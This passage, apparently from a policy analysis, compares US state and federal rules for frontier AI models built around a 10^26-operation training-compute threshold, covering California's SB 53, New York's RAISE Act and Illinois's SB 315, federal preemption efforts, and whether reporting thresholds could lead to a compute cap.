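| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
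| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

Illinois restored the audit and the shorter deadline that California had given up. Latham & Watkins describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind in the US. The requirement did not cause a political fight. The vote in the Illinois House was 110 to 0, according to *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

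Illinois's SB 3444 also uses the 10^26 figure, but in a bill meant to protect developers. It would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. A model would qualify if its training used more than 10^26 operations or cost over $100 million in computing. A company just below both thresholds would therefore have a reason to train a little more to qualify for the protection.

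Lawmakers had practical reasons to copy the definition. Developers that already had to track their totals for California would not need a second method, and a state that chose its own number would have had to defend it. Neither reason required 10^26 to still mark the frontier. Grok 4 had far exceeded it five months before Hochul signed and a year before Pritzker did.

### Federal attempts to override the states

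A federal law could still override all three laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the administration kept pursuing the idea. In December it set out plans for overriding state AI laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Pillsbury reports that the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which is unrelated to training compute.

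Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill, released in Congress around the start of June 2026, that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. If a bill like that covered frontier models, it could suspend state thresholds such as the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, and changing the number would not prevent that.

Illinois and New York have prepared for a milder outcome, in which developers could meet state requirements by following a federal rule. Illinois would allow this if the federal rule had equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. New York has a similar provision for incident reports.

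Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), would not meet those conditions and doesn't use a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

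A test of cyber ability can catch a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which all three state laws would miss. But it covers only one kind of danger, and outsiders can't check a classified threshold. Like any capability test, it also gives no notice before training. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order does not address overriding state laws or a national disclosure standard, both of which the administration had listed as priorities six months earlier.

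The order also complicates the story of the 2025 revocation, because the same president was asking companies for early access to their models less than 17 months after ending their duty to share safety tests. The new arrangement was voluntary, and it covered models based on their capability rather than the computation used to train them.

### Legal form, duties and headroom

Three differences could explain why some rules lasted: whether the rule was an order or a statute, how much it required of developers, and how far its threshold was above the compute used to train existing models. In the table, headroom compares 10^26 operations with the training compute of the largest known model released by the time officials decided the rule's fate.

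| Rule | Legal form | Strongest demand | Headroom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Order | Report plans and test results | Twofold | Trump revoked it |
| SB 1047 | Bill | Withhold an unsafe model | Twofold | Newsom vetoed it |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Regulation | Get a license to export weights | None | Commerce abandoned it |
| SB 53 | Statute | Publish and follow a safety framework | None | In force |
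| RAISE Act, original text | Bill | Withhold an unsafe model | None | Hochul signed after agreeing changes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Statute | Publish and follow a safety framework | None | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute | Pass through a yearly audit | None | Starts January 2027 |

Headroom, meaning a threshold's distance above the frontier, is the weakest explanation. SB 53 passed without any, while the executive order was revoked despite having some. This doesn't show that a lack of headroom helps, because the export framework also had none by the time Commerce abandoned it. Lawmakers mostly seem to have given headroom little weight. They cared about how many companies a rule would affect, and that number stayed small throughout. It could grow, since Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of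 more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030.

Legal form explains how rules end better than it explains why they are adopted. Trump could revoke the executive order with his signature alone. Ending SB 53 would take a majority in both houses of the California legislature and a willing governor, or a federal law that overrode it. But no government has yet wanted to end a 10^26 statute. The executive order lasted 448 days, and SB 53 won't reach 448 days from its signing until 21 December 2026.

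The best-supported explanation is that thresholds were more likely to survive when they triggered lighter duties. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, governor and compute threshold, but Newsom signed only SB 53, which required less of developers. This comparison isn't conclusive because too much else changed that year, including the revocation of the federal order, the expert group's report and the new revenue test. New York provides a second comparison, in which headroom was zero throughout. The governor there also accepted the bill only after negotiating away the ban on releasing unsafe models.

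Illinois only partly fits that explanation. Its audits will cost developers more than California's reports do, but the bill passed the House with no votes against it. The important difference may therefore be between laws that make a company show the state what it is doing and laws that let the state keep a product off the market. Even light duties did not protect the 2023 order once a president who opposed it took office.

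Party control explains the outcomes about as well as legal form does. Democratic governors signed all three surviving laws, and a Republican administration ended both federal rules. But the Illinois vote and the support of some conservatives are evidence against a purely partisan explanation. AEI, a center-right think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

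With so few cases, the firmest conclusion is that a rule doesn't need headroom to pass or stay in force. These cases don't show whether thresholds survived because they were in statutes or because those statutes imposed light requirements, since no state has enacted a 10^26 statute that lets officials block a release.

### From a reporting threshold to a compute cap

The survival of SB 53 is weak evidence that a compute cap could survive politically, because a developer that crosses a reporting threshold only has to do some paperwork, while one that reaches a cap has to stop training the model.

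Reporting costs a company far less than a cap would. At $500 an hour, the 330 hours a year that Commerce expected reporting to take would cost $165,000. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about 3,000 times as much, and a company barred from building a model might lose even more in sales. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is about 0.2% of Grok 4's training cost. A company would readily pay that to break a cap, so a cap would need much stronger enforcement, which would attract stronger opposition.

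Companies have fought over far less, including a delay of a few weeks in a voluntary program. An earlier draft of the White House's June 2026 order allowed the government 90 days of early access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

A cap could still pass easily if legislators set it well above existing models, because at first it would stop nobody. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a cap with tenfold headroom would bind after about 17 months. Developers would see that date coming and could lobby in the meantime for repeal or a higher number. The political test of a cap would therefore begin as the first model approached it, whereas a reporting threshold faces little extra resistance when models cross it, as happened in 2025.

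A cap at 10^26 would also make disputes about counting more serious. The difference between 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26 operations matters little to a large developer under SB 53, but under a cap it could decide whether the company finished training its main product. Developers would have reason to sue over every unclear case, such as how to count distillation or text written by a larger model.

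The closest precedents for a cap are three sets of rules that would have let officials keep a model from some of its users. California's governor vetoed one, New York's governor had another removed in negotiations, and the Commerce Department dropped its export license requirements before most of them applied. None of these was a cap, though they resemble one more than any disclosure law does. Opinion may also have shifted since the break-ins of July 2026.

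Supporters reasonably reply that reporting rules make a later cap easier to adopt. Three states now share a legal definition of training compute that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so legislators drafting a cap would already have a definition to use. Developers must know their compute totals to tell whether the rules cover them. State offices will receive incident reports, and a series of alarming ones could build support for limits that voters would reject today. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* makes the related point that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy. Illinois added audits to California's model within a year, which is some evidence that states can add duties once a definition is familiar.

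This is plausible, but only the definition would carry over to a cap, not the number. Outside estimates already put several models above 10^26, so a cap at that level would forbid companies from repeating training runs they have already finished. Legislators would have to choose a new figure and defend it. Disclosure laws could also make a cap harder to pass if opponents can cite them as proof that the states are already handling the problem. Newsom's "false sense of security" objection to SB 1047 applies better to these disclosure laws than it did to that bill.

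The existing reports would not help officials much with enforcement either. In all three states, the report on a new model can leave out the number of operations used to train it. A state that wanted to keep the option of a cap could start by asking for that number.
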